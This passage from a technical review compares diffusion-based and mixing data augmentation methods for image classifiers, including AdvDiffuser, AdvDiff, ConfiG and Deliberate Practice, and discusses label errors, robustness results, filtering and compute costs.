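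The evidence that the classifier relies less on backgrounds is mixed. Wang, Wei and colleagues highlight a 6.5-point gain for waterbirds on land, but waterbirds on water also gained 4.3 points. Landbirds gained more on land, their usual background (2.2 points), than on water (0.4 points). The test did not include Mixup. The cut-out birds may also look artificial in ways that affect some classifiers more than others.

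### Label errors in mixed pictures

Each method assumes that its label matches what remains visible, and each assumption can fail in a different way.

| Method | Label | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Both classes, weighted like the pixels | One object hides the other, or the blend looks like neither |
| CutMix | Both classes, weighted by area | The patch contains only background, or covers the main object |
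| DiffuseMix | The original class | The edit changes the object, or the object lies mostly in a badly edited half |
| Diff-Mix | Target class s^γ, original class 1 − s^γ | The edit changes the animal more or less than the formula assumes |

Diff-Mix results show that the label rule can greatly affect accuracy even when the images stay the same. With five photographs per species and an edit strength of s = 0.5, the linear rule (γ = 1) lowered accuracy by 2.31 points compared with no generated images. Setting γ = 0.1, which gives the target class a weight of 0.93, raised accuracy by 6.18 points. This suggests that a half-strength edit changes a bird's apparent species by much more than half.

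A mixed label can work better than giving the target class the whole label. With the full training set and s = 0.7, γ = 0.5 added 1.30 points, while giving the target class the whole label added 0.63. Some edited birds probably keep features of the original species, and a mixed label also discourages overconfidence, as in Mixup.

DiffuseMix relies mainly on the choice of prompt to protect against label errors. Islam and colleagues found that longer, more descriptive prompts could distort both the object and the background, and one such prompt turned a small CIFAR-100 image completely black.

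### What generation adds, and its cost

A diffusion model can put a bird in a new setting or turn a summer scene into a snowy one, which averaging pixels cannot do. Gowal and colleagues found that blends of training photographs mostly stay close to the originals. The best evidence that the extra variety from diffusion improves robustness is Diff-Mix's modest gain on one dataset, Waterbirds. Neither diffusion method showed a reliable advantage against strong attacks in these experiments.

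Both methods also rely on the outside data used to train Stable Diffusion, while Mixup and CutMix use only the training photographs. The comparisons therefore do not isolate the benefit of better mixing. A fairer comparison would also train every method under the same protocol, as Li and colleagues did for diffusion-based augmentation.

Wang, Wei and colleagues needed about three hours to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the roughly 6,000 CUB photographs and two and a half hours to generate 30,000 images, using four RTX 3090 GPUs. That comes to about 22 GPU-hours before the classifier starts training. At their reported speed of 4,179 images per GPU-hour, making one edited picture for each ImageNet photograph would take a little over 300 GPU-hours, not counting fine-tuning.

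DiffuseMix needs no fine-tuning but still runs a diffusion model for every edit. Researchers can store the images from either method and reuse them for many classifiers, which spreads out the computation. Puzzle Mix takes less computation because it needs no generator, only an extra forward and backward pass through the classifier for each batch. With the number of epochs halved to compensate, a WRN-28-10 trained with Puzzle Mix still reached 83.77% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, two points above Mixup with full-length training.

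## Image variations and deliberately hard images: unCLIP, AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff

unCLIP makes variations of a picture that keep its content, and it takes no account of the classifier that will train on them. AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff use a classifier's gradients to make pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Such hard images might teach a classifier more per picture than plain variations do. However, researchers designed AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff as attacks, and the headline figure for both is the attack success rate, the percentage of images that fool a finished classifier. A high success rate does not show that the images are good training data.

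### unCLIP: decoding a description of the picture

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues introduced unCLIP in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). It builds on CLIP, which turns a picture x into an embedding z, a list of numbers that describes the picture's content. unCLIP trains a diffusion model, the decoder, to go the other way and produce a picture from z. The training goal is the usual one for diffusion models, except that the network also receives the embedding:

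minimize ‖n − n̂(x_t, t, z)‖²,

where n is the added noise and n̂ is the network's prediction. To generate from a caption, another network first predicts a suitable embedding.

unCLIP makes a variation of a photograph by computing the photograph's embedding and decoding it with some randomness. The embedding records the main objects and the overall style but not every detail, so a variation of a photograph of a frog on a leaf might show a slightly different frog on a different leaf.

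The variation can keep the photograph's label if the embedding records whatever separates the classes. This is a safe assumption for frogs and trucks but less safe for two similar species of bird. However, if a classifier relies on leaves to recognize frogs, variations that keep the leaves will not correct it.

### AdvDiffuser: an attack at every denoising step

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) edits a photograph by running a small attack at each step of the diffusion process.

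1. The diffusion model removes some noise, which gives x̃.
2. PGD, the attack used in adversarial training, changes x̃ to raise the classifier's loss:

   x̂ = the x that maximizes L(f(x), y), with ‖x − x̃‖₂ ≤ kβ_t.

   Here β_t is the amount of noise in the diffusion schedule at that step, and k sets the strength of the attack (0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet). The permitted change shrinks as the picture becomes clearer.
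3. A mask m brings back the important parts of the original photograph, with noise added to match the current step:

   new picture = m ⊙ original + (1 − m) ⊙ x̂.

Suppose a pixel's value is 120 in the noised original and 140 after the attack. On the frog's head, where m might be 0.9, the new value is 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 140 = 122. In the background, where m might be 0.1, it is 138. The next denoising step removes changes that look unnatural, so the remaining changes tend to follow the shapes in the picture.

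The mask comes from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions a classifier uses to recognize a class. This is a weakness if the classifier relies on the wrong region. If it recognizes seabirds by the water, for example, the mask would protect the water and allow the bird to be changed.

AdvDiffuser can also start from pure noise and a class label, with no photograph and no mask.

Used as an attack, AdvDiffuser defeats classifiers that withstand small perturbations well. One CIFAR-10 classifier from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which was trained on DDPM images, keeps 80.42% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 but only 11.77% under AdvDiffuser. Chen and colleagues label the 11.77% an attack success rate, but it must be the remaining accuracy, since the same column gives 0.27% for a classifier with no defence. Training on generated images therefore protected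 this classifier against the attack it was trained for, but much less against larger, natural-looking changes.

### AdvDiff: guidance towards a wrong class

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) argue in *AdvDiff* that using PGD inside a diffusion model disturbs the sampling process and lowers image quality. They instead derive their change to the process from the sampling rule.

Ordinary sampling draws the next picture x from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². AdvDiff asks for pictures that the classifier f is also likely to assign to a chosen wrong class y_a. By Bayes' theorem, this multiplies the Gaussian by the probability p_f(y_a | x). Close to μ, the logarithm of that probability is roughly a straight line with slope g, so the product is proportional to

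exp(−‖x − μ‖²/2σ² + (x − μ)·g),

which is proportional to exp(−‖x − μ − σ²g‖²/2σ²). This is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by σ²g. In practice, the method draws x as usual and then adds the shift:

x* = x + s σ² ∇ log p_f(y_a | x),

where s sets the strength. Classifier-free guidance meanwhile keeps pulling the picture towards the true class y.

AdvDiff also adjusts the starting noise. It generates a complete picture, computes the gradient that would raise the classifier's probability of y_a for that picture, and adds a multiple of this gradient to the initial noise. It repeats this from the adjusted noise for up to ten rounds on MNIST and five on ImageNet, and keeps the pictures that the classifier assigns to y_a.

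The derivation is sound as an approximation, but p_f is only the probability that the classifier assigns to a label, and the classifier can be wrong. p_f(8) is high both for a picture of a 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 and for a picture that really shows an 8. When the true class is 3, only the guidance towards that class stops AdvDiff from drawing an actual 8.

### What happened when classifiers trained on these images

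Chen and colleagues tested AdvDiffuser as a source of training images on CIFAR-10, using it in place of the usual attack during adversarial training. They tried versions that edited photographs, generated images from scratch or did both. The baseline, a classifier from Engstrom and colleagues, was trained on standard ℓ2 attacks. A classifier with the same architecture as the baseline, trained without adversarial training, had a clean accuracy of 94.7%.

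| Test | Edited photographs | From scratch | Both | ℓ2 adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.8% | 61.2% | 67.0% | 90.2% |
| ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | 8.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 33.4% |
| ℓ2 attack, 1 | 7.8% | 25.4% | 13.6% | 38.6% |
| JPEG (changes to the compressed image) | 3.0% | 17.6% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| ReColorAdv (shifted colours) | 39.0% | 34.4% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| LPA (changes limited by perceived difference) | 35.6% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 0.0% |
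| StAdv (shifted pixel positions) | 1.5% | 6.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The AdvDiffuser classifiers did much better against LPA, which completely defeated the ℓ2-trained classifier. The methods were about equal on colour shifts, and all four classifiers did badly on shifted pixel positions. Every AdvDiffuser version did worse than ordinary adversarial training against the standard ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

Training on images generated from scratch gave the best average accuracy over the six attacks, 22.9% against 19.5% for ℓ2 training, but clean accuracy was 29 points lower than with ℓ2 training. Training on edited photographs reduced clean accuracy less, but average accuracy under attack was only 15.8%. Chen and colleagues conclude that AdvDiffuser can provide robustness to attacks unseen in training. The table supports this conclusion for LPA and, with images generated from scratch, for JPEG, but it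 does not show a general improvement over adversarial training.

The training test for AdvDiff is smaller. In *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST digits with 1,000 AdvDiff images per class and compared the result with those of ordinary training and of adversarial training on PGD attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AdvDiff |
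|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| With AdvDiff images | 99.2% | 16.8% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 95.2% | 79.2% | 13.5% |

Each kind of training protected mainly against its own attack. Training on AdvDiff images raised accuracy by 24.7 points under AdvDiff and 16.1 under PGD, without lowering clean accuracy. PGD training raised accuracy far more under PGD but by only 5.6 points under AdvDiff. Dai and colleagues say the gain against AdvDiff was limited because AdvDiff can generate new images from an unlimited number of starting points, and a fixed training set covers only a few of them.

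Neither experiment includes the most important control, training on the same number of ordinary images from the same generator. Some of the gain could therefore come from adding generated images in general rather than from their difficulty. MNIST is also a very easy dataset, and results on it often don't carry over to photographs.

#### No common comparison

No published table appears to compare unCLIP, AdvDiffuser, AdvDiff and Mixup as training data. The tests above use different datasets, networks and attacks, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods.

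Dai and colleagues compare AdvDiff with AdvDiffuser on ImageNet, but only as attacks, and they had to write their own version of AdvDiffuser. AdvDiff fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 with 99.8% of its images and AdvDiffuser with 95.4%. The FID was 16.2 for AdvDiff, 26.8 for AdvDiffuser and 12.3 for the AdvDiff generator without an attack. The lower FID suggests that AdvDiff's images are closer to real ones than AdvDiffuser's, but the comparison did not test which images train a better classifier.

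### Why hard images have more wrong labels

Choosing images because they fool a classifier can concentrate label errors. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, of which 200 fool the classifier and 50 show the wrong class. If all 50 are among the 200, keeping only the images that fool the classifier raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 25%.

| Images | Show the right class | Show the wrong class | Label error |
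|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| The 200 that fool the classifier | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| The 800 that do not | 800 | 0 | 0% |

Keeping only the images that fool the classifier raises label error from 5% to 25%, because wrong-class images are more likely than others to be kept. A decent classifier will usually predict the class that such an image really shows. If the generator is meant to produce a dog but produces a cat, the classifier predicts "cat", and the attack counts this correct prediction as a success. If wrong-class images were no more likely than others to be kept, they would make up only 10 of the 200 kept images, and label error would stay at 5%.

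As a classifier improves, wrong labels make up a larger share of the images that fool it. If it misclassifies only 50 of the valid images instead of 150, 100 images fool it in total, and half of them have the wrong label. Hard images for the strongest classifiers therefore need the most careful label checks.

Dai and colleagues measured this kind of error on MNIST by asking 20 people to flag any images that showed the wrong digit, among five images of each digit. People flagged 102 out of 1,000 for AdvDiff and 425 out of 1,000 for U-GAN, an earlier attack that uses a GAN. The 1,000 are probably the judgements of 20 people on 50 images each, not 1,000 different images. A label error of about 10% is high for handwritten digits, where the classifier's error on clean images was 1%.

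These errors affect the test results as well as the training data. The 7.9% accuracy under AdvDiff in the MNIST table is 100% minus the attack's 92.1% success rate. When an image shows the wrong digit and the classifier reads that digit correctly, this calculation counts the correct answer as a mistake, so true accuracy under AdvDiff is probably somewhat higher for all three classifiers.

Ordinary adversarial training mostly avoids this problem, because perturbations within its small limit rarely turn a dog into a cat. AdvDiff has no such limit, and AdvDiffuser limits each step but not the total change. Both can therefore produce more kinds of hard images, but those images are more likely to have the wrong label.

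### NatADiff: borrowing features from the wrong class

In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue that AdvDiff-style guidance often produces the wrong kind of hard image. Many tiny perturbations to any picture will fool an ordinary classifier. Guidance from the classifier's gradients tends to find one of these, while the diffusion model keeps the rest of the picture normal. The result is almost the same picture that the generator would have made without guidance, plus a perturbation that people can hardly see.

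If so, training on AdvDiff images may resemble ordinary adversarial training on generated images but require much more computation. Dai and colleagues' measurements fit this view. AdvDiff images scored 0.96 on SSIM, which measures similarity to a reference picture and gives identical pictures a score of 1.

Photographs that fool classifiers without any attack are often different. Many contain something that usually accompanies another class. A classifier that associates sharks with the ocean may misclassify a shark lying on sand. NatADiff tries to create such pictures by mixing two prompts, one for the true class and one for both classes together. If v_y is the direction in which the prompt "burger" changes the predicted noise, and v_both is the direction for "banana and burger", the prediction becomes

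noise without a prompt + (1 − μ)ω v_y + μρ v_both,

where ω and ρ set the strength of the prompts and μ sets how far the picture moves towards the combination. Collins and colleagues used μ = 0.2. They add a classifier gradient towards "banana", but compute it from several transformed copies of the picture, such as rotated or cropped ones. Tiny perturbations usually stop working after such changes, so the averaged gradient favours visible features. At some steps, the method also adds noise back and denoises again to repair damage to the picture.

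Collins and colleagues generated images to fool a ResNet-50 and then tested them on other ImageNet classifiers. With randomly chosen wrong classes, NatADiff images fooled an Inception-v3 60.1% of the time, compared with 35.0% for AdvDiff-style guidance. Choosing a wrong class similar to the true one raised these figures to 68.3% and 42.5%. The images also fooled adversarially trained networks, which suggests that their difficulty doesn't come from tiny perturbations alone.

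The success rates probably overstate the attacks' effect. The only unattacked images in the comparison are photographs, which the classifiers got wrong 5.7% of the time on average. But classifiers also make many mistakes on ordinary generated images; Bansal and Grover's ResNeXt-101, for example, got 44% of its Stable Diffusion images wrong with no attack. AdvDiff-style images with random wrong classes fooled other classifiers about a third of the time, whichever classifier they had targeted. This is what one would expect if most of those mistakes had nothing to do with the attack.

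Collins and colleagues also attribute part of one high success rate to visible image artifacts. When they attacked ViT-H, a large transformer, with random wrong classes, the average success rate was 73.2%, the highest in their comparison. The FID to ImageNet photographs was 88.0, against 53.9 when they used similar classes. Images with such artifacts can fool classifiers but teach them little about natural photographs.

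Blending classes also creates a problem for training, because a picture made from "banana and burger" may contain both but is labelled only "burger". Collins and colleagues tested NatADiff as an attack, so their results do not show whether training on such pictures would help. The method is also slow. Each picture took about 103 seconds on an RTX 4090, so making one for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs would take roughly 34,000 GPU-hours. That is about a hundred times as long as with Diff-Mix, though Diff-Mix was timed on a different type of GPU.

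### Images on which a teacher and a student disagree

Some of the best evidence for training on hard images comes from ConfiG, a method that uses a second classifier to help keep the labels correct. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube and colleagues, 2025) applies it to knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the predicted probabilities of a large teacher. ConfiG looks for images that the teacher classifies confidently and the student does not.

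The reason for using disagreement between teacher and student comes from an experiment in which Popp and colleagues trained the student to recognize celebrities' gender using only photographs of young blond women and older men who were not blond. The student could learn hair colour instead of gender. On test photographs covering all combinations, the teacher and student disagreed 2,351 times, and 96% of those cases came from groups missing from the training data. Disagreement therefore pointed to the shortcut without anyone having to identify it beforehand.

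For a target class y, ConfiG adjusts the inputs to Stable Diffusion to minimize

(student's confidence in y)² + (1 − teacher's confidence in y)².

These invented cases show how the formula works.

| Picture generated for the label "woman" | Student's confidence | Teacher's confidence | Value to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young blond woman | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| Older woman with brown hair | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.050 |
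| Man | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.820 |

An attack on the student alone would favour the picture of the man, because the student's confidence is lowest on it. ConfiG favours the picture of the older woman, because the teacher model still classifies it correctly. ConfiG also starts by editing a photograph of another class towards the target class, much as Diff-Mix does. For example, a photograph of an older man might become one of an older woman with the same grey hair.

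#### Results on missing groups

Popp and colleagues used three datasets with missing groups. CelebA-HQ is the celebrity task. SpuCo Birds has waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land in training, and BAR shows six sports in different places at test time than in training. All the students are small vision transformers, and the teacher is a CLIP model. The researchers roughly matched the computation each method used to generate images, so Diff-Mix could make 28 images per photograph for every one ConfiG made.

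The table includes DA-Fusion, which edits photographs with a diffusion model without targeting hard cases, and ActGen, which makes images that are hard for the student without using a teacher. "Worst group" is the student's lowest accuracy on any group.

| Training images | CelebA-HQ, worst group | SpuCo Birds, average | SpuCo Birds, worst group | BAR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 53.44% | 56.53% | 12.97% | 37.69% |
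| DA-Fusion | 67.96% | 71.45% | 30.20% | 53.03% |
| Diff-Mix | 70.63% | 69.49% | 32.13% | 59.28% |
| ActGen | 75.68% | 64.54% | 25.97% | 55.71% |
| ConfiG | 88.15% | 73.38% | 39.50% | 58.66% |

ConfiG did best in three columns and was 0.62 points behind Diff-Mix on BAR, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Its largest advantage was on CelebA-HQ, where it scored 12.5 points above ActGen. ActGen, which aims only for images that are difficult for the student, was less reliable. It beat the plain edits of DA-Fusion on CelebA-HQ and BAR but was about seven points worse on average on SpuCo Birds. Popp and colleagues show an example in which ActGen changes the person's gender instead of an irrelevant feature, so the image's label is no longer correct.

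Hard images compare favourably with plain edits, but not all of ConfiG's advantage comes from difficulty. Popp and colleagues tested ConfiG's components separately.

| Training images | CelebA-HQ, worst group | SpuCo Birds, average | BAR, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 53.44% | 56.53% | 37.69% |
| Search for disagreement only | 71.11% | 61.53% | 39.40% |
| Editing one class into another only | 86.99% | 66.64% | 44.09% |
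| ConfiG, both parts | 88.15% | 73.38% | 58.66% |

On CelebA-HQ, editing across classes produced almost all of the gain, and the search for disagreement added only 1.16 points. On BAR, neither part helped much alone, but together they added 21 points. The search probably works better when it starts from a picture with unfamiliar surroundings, because small changes to an ordinary training picture can't easily produce a new setting.

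Popp and colleagues also tested ConfiG on 100 ImageNet classes. A small transformer's clean accuracy rose from 71.46% with real images to 80.02% with ConfiG, compared with 78.36% with ActGen. Its score on a test of reliance on misleading features rose from 54.05 to 62.36. This gain may partly reflect a better classifier overall, since clean accuracy rose by a similar amount.

#### How ConfiG combines with Mixup

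Popp and colleagues also combined both diffusion methods with Mixup. Every row uses stronger random crops and flips than the earlier results.

| Training | CelebA-HQ, worst group | SpuCo Birds, worst group | BAR, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 69.97% | 17.63% | 52.17% |
| Real images, Mixup | 74.35% | 37.20% | 61.70% |
| Diff-Mix, Mixup | 77.65% | 43.00% | 65.62% |
| ConfiG | 90.98% | 42.10% | 65.39% |
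| ConfiG, Mixup | 89.95% | 51.57% | 68.81% |

Mixup was a strong alternative on two of the three datasets. It more than doubled worst-group accuracy on SpuCo Birds, and with stronger crops and flips it scored higher on BAR than any diffusion method had with basic crops. ConfiG still added 7 to 16 points to Mixup, so the two supply partly different information. Adding Mixup to ConfiG helped on SpuCo Birds and BAR but not on CelebA-HQ. Since Mixup lowered accuracy in Siedel and colleagues' pipeline, Mixup's effect seems to depend on the task and the rest of the training setup.

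#### What the teacher contributes

ConfiG needs a teacher that does not share the student's shortcut. If both classifiers relied on water to recognize waterbirds, they would make the same mistake and ConfiG would not find it. CLIP, the teacher, was trained on a huge web collection and had a worst-group accuracy of 93.80% on SpuCo Birds. With a weaker teacher on CelebA-HQ, accuracy averaged equally over the groups fell from 95.67% to 90.16%, still above Diff-Mix's 86.62%.

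The teacher also supplies the training targets, so the student learns the teacher's probabilities for each picture rather than the label the generator was supposed to draw. If an edit accidentally turns a woman into a man, the teacher can correct the target. The results therefore don't show that hard images would work as well with fixed labels, which most training uses. Popp and colleagues tested missing groups and misleading backgrounds in these experiments, and did not measure accuracy under adversarial attack.

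### Hard images or plain variations?

The case for hard images is that a classifier learns little from most extra images it already classifies correctly. ConfiG supports this, since one targeted image per photograph usually worked at least as well as 28 edits from Diff-Mix. The AdvDiffuser results also show that training on unrestricted changes can protect a classifier against an attack such as LPA, to which ordinary ℓ2 training leaves it highly vulnerable.

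Whether an image is hard depends on the classifier and how far it has been trained. AdvDiff fooled the ResNet-50 it targeted with 99.8% of its images, but images made the same way fooled a ResNet-152 only 20.5% of the time. A version that steers images away from the true class, instead of towards a chosen wrong one, raised the ResNet-152 figure to 52.0% but lowered image quality. Hard images may also become easy as the classifier learns, and generating new ones during training is slow. Dai and colleagues report 9.2 seconds per image for AdvDiff and 38.6 for AdvDiffuser, so a million AdvDiff images would take about 2,600 hours on one GPU.

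Plain variations are easier to reuse than deliberately hard images, and their labels are usually more reliable. But they can preserve the shortcut that a classifier needs to unlearn, and the MixDiff experiments showed that adding them to the training set does not always help.

Plain generated images with ordinary adversarial training are better supported for resistance to small perturbations, because PGD already makes each image hard for the current classifier with little risk of making its label wrong. A targeted search has stronger support for addressing shortcuts and missing groups, provided that a reliable teacher checks the images. Without one, people would have to check the labels of the images that fool the classifier before training on them.

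## Experiments on how many generated images to add and which to keep

Methods for adding generated images differ in so many settings that comparing their published results rarely shows which setting mattered. Ablations are clearer because they change one setting and keep the rest fixed. Most measure only clean accuracy, so the figures below are clean accuracy except where natural distribution shift is mentioned.

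### Seven methods under one protocol

Li and colleagues rewrote seven diffusion-based methods in one codebase. All seven used Stable Diffusion 1.5 or an editing model built on it, and generated five images per photograph (α = 5). Within each task, every method used the same photographs and training schedule.

The training sets were small. On general datasets, a ResNet-50 was trained from scratch on 25 to 250 photographs per class. On birds and aircraft, a ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on one to ten photographs per class. Among the methods in the table, Real Guidance edits photographs with SDEdit and a simple prompt, while GIF adds varied prompts and adjusts the starting noise to make the images more diverse. Diff-Aug uses the same fine-tuned generator as Diff-Mix but edits each photograph within its own class.

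| Training images | Caltech-101 (objects) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Birds, 5 per class | Aircraft, 5 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 49.95% | 55.22% | 65.28% | 52.24% | 32.26% |
| Mixup | 51.75% | 58.06% | 67.45% | 48.51% | 31.45% |
| Real Guidance | 67.20% | 66.69% | 76.83% | 52.78% | 32.93% |
| GIF | 76.11% | 68.23% | 78.63% | 52.32% | 35.12% |
| DiffuseMix | 62.74% | 58.63% | 73.96% | 54.48% | 37.04% |
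| DA-Fusion | 67.65% | 66.74% | 76.71% | 59.37% | 33.43% |
| Diff-Aug | 72.35% | 68.82% | 77.24% | 60.12% | 36.24% |
| Diff-Mix | 75.80% | 71.37% | 78.29% | 63.41% | 40.59% |

Diff-Mix gained 11.2 points here, more than the 8.5 points the Diff-Mix paper reported with five photographs per bird species. DiffuseMix beat Mixup on CIFAR-100 by only 0.57 points, less than the variation between runs, whereas Islam and colleagues had reported a lead of 5.66 points with the full dataset.

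On the general datasets, part of every gain may come from longer training, because the classifiers trained with generated images used about four to five times as many GPU-hours as the real-only baseline. Longer training doesn't explain the results on birds and aircraft, where generated images replaced photographs at random and the training set stayed the same size.

Li and colleagues also tested natural distribution shift on DomainNet. They trained on 20 photographs per class, tested on five other styles, and named those styles in the prompts. Diff-Mix raised accuracy on sketches from 2.28% to 24.90%, but it also doubled accuracy on photographs, from 24.52% to 49.68%. Diff-Aug was almost as accurate on photographs (48.93%) but reached only 14.81% on sketches, so higher accuracy on photographs cannot explain most of Diff-Mix's ten-point lead on sketches. No method exceeded 5.1% on quick line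 drawings.

### Where generated images lowered accuracy

The clearest failures occurred on Semi-iNat, a collection of 9,721 photographs of animals, plants and fungi. Each photograph is labeled by species, family and order, so the same pictures can be used to test finer or coarser classes.

| Training images | 810 species | 339 families | 123 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 41.88% | 47.85% | 54.96% |
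| Real Guidance | 38.96% | 44.78% | 53.85% |
| GIF | 37.83% | 43.91% | 53.16% |
| Diff-Aug | 32.91% | 43.96% | 54.58% |
| Diff-Mix | 37.04% | 45.06% | 55.42% |

All four methods made classification worse at the species and family levels, and only Diff-Mix improved it at the order level. Li and colleagues attribute this to the generator's errors in the details that separate related species. An image with such errors may still show the right order. Even at the order level, classification tended to improve for insects and fungi that stood out from their background but tended to worsen for plants.

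Similar problems occurred with medical images. With 25 photographs of each type of blood cell, light edits from Real Guidance raised accuracy from a baseline of 77.67% to 86.67%. Diff-Mix, which tries to turn one type of cell into another, lowered accuracy from the same baseline to 70.44%, and its results varied widely between runs. Its average accuracy was below the baseline in all four medical tests.

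### How many to add, and how

Li and colleagues varied the number of real and generated images separately on Caltech-101, using GIF.

| Generated images per photograph (α) | With 20% of the photographs | With 40% of the photographs | With all the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.27% | 24.19% | 54.33% |
| 1 | 21.64% | 31.27% | 60.23% |
| 5 | 34.96% | 54.56% | 76.49% |
| 10 | 41.98% | 61.42% | 79.21% |
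| 20 | 49.58% | 66.06% | 82.04% |

Accuracy was still rising at α = 20, but each extra image helped less. With all the photographs, the first five generated images per photograph added 22 points and the next fifteen added fewer than six. Generated images also improved accuracy less than additional photographs did. Training on a fifth of the photographs plus 20 generated images for each gave accuracy nearly five points lower than training on all the photographs alone, even though the training set was about four times as large.

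The best way to combine generated images with photographs depended on whether the classifier was pretrained. For classifiers trained from scratch, adding all the generated images to the photographs worked best. On CIFAR-100 with GIF, this gave 68.23% accuracy, compared with about 62.5% for randomly swapping photographs for generated images. For pretrained classifiers with few photographs, swapping was usually slightly better and took less time. Discarding the photographs usually reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it fell to 31.78%, far below the result from training on photographs alone. DiffuseMix was an exception on birds, probably because each of its images keeps half of a photograph.

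### Clear labels or varied pictures

A rough formula shows how much variety guidance gives up for clearer labels. With guidance weight w, a diffusion model produces a picture x of class y roughly in proportion to

p(x) × p(y | x)^(1+w),

where p(x) is how common the picture is overall and p(y | x) is how clearly it shows the class. Suppose three kinds of picture are equally common. In this invented example, the prompt asks for a school bus.

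| Picture | p(bus given the picture) | Share at w = 0 | Share at w = 2 | Share at w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical yellow bus | 0.9 | 56% | 77% | 96% |
| Bus from an unusual angle | 0.6 | 38% | 23% | 4% |
| Some other vehicle | 0.1 | 6% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

A guidance weight of 2 removes nearly all images of the wrong vehicle and keeps many of the unusual views. A weight of 7 also removes most of the unusual views but barely improves label quality. Generating training images therefore usually needs weaker guidance than generating attractive pictures. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, used a weight of 2 for their longest training runs, in line with earlier work.

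Precision and recall measure the two sides of this trade-off separately. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in a network's feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Li and colleagues used Real Guidance at a very low edit strength on birds, with five photographs per class. The generated images had a precision of 0.99, a recall of 0.05 and the best FID in the comparison, but raised accuracy by only half a point. Images from Diff-Mix had a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.36, and raised accuracy by 11 points.

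High recall doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. On Caltech-101, DiffuseMix had by far the highest recall (0.87) and the highest precision (0.82), but the lowest accuracy of the six methods measured. This is probably also because each DiffuseMix image includes half of a real photograph, which keeps it close to real images without adding much.

#### Prompt wording

More detailed prompts helped during generation but not during fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Diff-Aug's generator on detailed captions instead of class names, accuracy with five photographs per bird species fell from 60.36% to 54.87%. They suspect the extra words made it harder for the generator to learn what each class name meant.

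Adding descriptions only during image generation raised accuracy slightly. For general objects, settings suggested by ChatGPT worked best, raising Diff-Aug's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.9 points. For birds, descriptions taken from other training photographs worked best, adding 0.8 points, perhaps because ChatGPT's suggestions were too unlike the way people photograph birds.

### What filters remove

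A filter scores each generated image and discards the lowest-scoring ones. Li and colleagues tested three scores:

- the probability of the intended class according to a classifier trained only on the photographs
- CLIP's score for the intended class compared with all the other classes
- CLIP's choice between two descriptions, one of the intended object and one without it

Filtering often failed to help. On general datasets, the harm from losing images usually outweighed the benefit of removing bad ones, and it grew as the filter became stricter. On bird and aircraft datasets, random swapping kept the training set the same size, but filters could still discard useful images.

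The classifier trained on photographs was poor at filtering generated images. It had overfitted a small training set, so it gave low scores to correct images that differed from its few examples, and those were often the most useful ones. CLIP was better on everyday objects but could not reliably tell bird species apart. For birds, the best filter used CLIP only to check whether the image showed a bird, which removes obvious failures but cannot detect the wrong species.

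A light filter can still be useful. On aircraft with ten photographs per class, removing 10% of Diff-Mix's pictures this way and using borrowed descriptions raised accuracy from 59.37% to 60.79%, though the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. In CNS-Bench, too, a CLIP filter removed many valid pictures, mostly difficult ones.

### Deliberate Practice: generating uncertain pictures

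Deliberate Practice, a method from Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, seeks out some of the images that a confidence filter would remove. It trains on generated images alone and uses real photographs only for validation.

1. Generate an initial set and start training.
2. Check accuracy on the validation photographs at regular intervals.
3. When accuracy stops improving, generate new pictures that the current classifier is unsure about, and add them to the training set.
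4. Repeat, then lower the learning rate and finish training without new pictures.

The method measures uncertainty as the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. At each denoising step, the method estimates the finished image and steers towards higher entropy. These invented predictions show how entropy differs from confidence in the label.

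| Picture generated for the label "dog" | p(dog) | p(cat) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a dog | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Dog in an odd pose | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Clear picture of a cat | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

A strict confidence filter removes both the odd pose and the mislabelled cat. An attack on the classifier favours the cat. Entropy favours the odd pose, but it does not exclude a picture too distorted to show a clear class.

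#### How many images it saved

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared Deliberate Practice with generating all the images in advance, using the same vision transformer and number of training steps. On ImageNet-100, Deliberate Practice matched the other method's best result with 7.5 times fewer images (400,000 instead of 3 million). On the full ImageNet, it did better with 20 times fewer (640,000 instead of 13 million).

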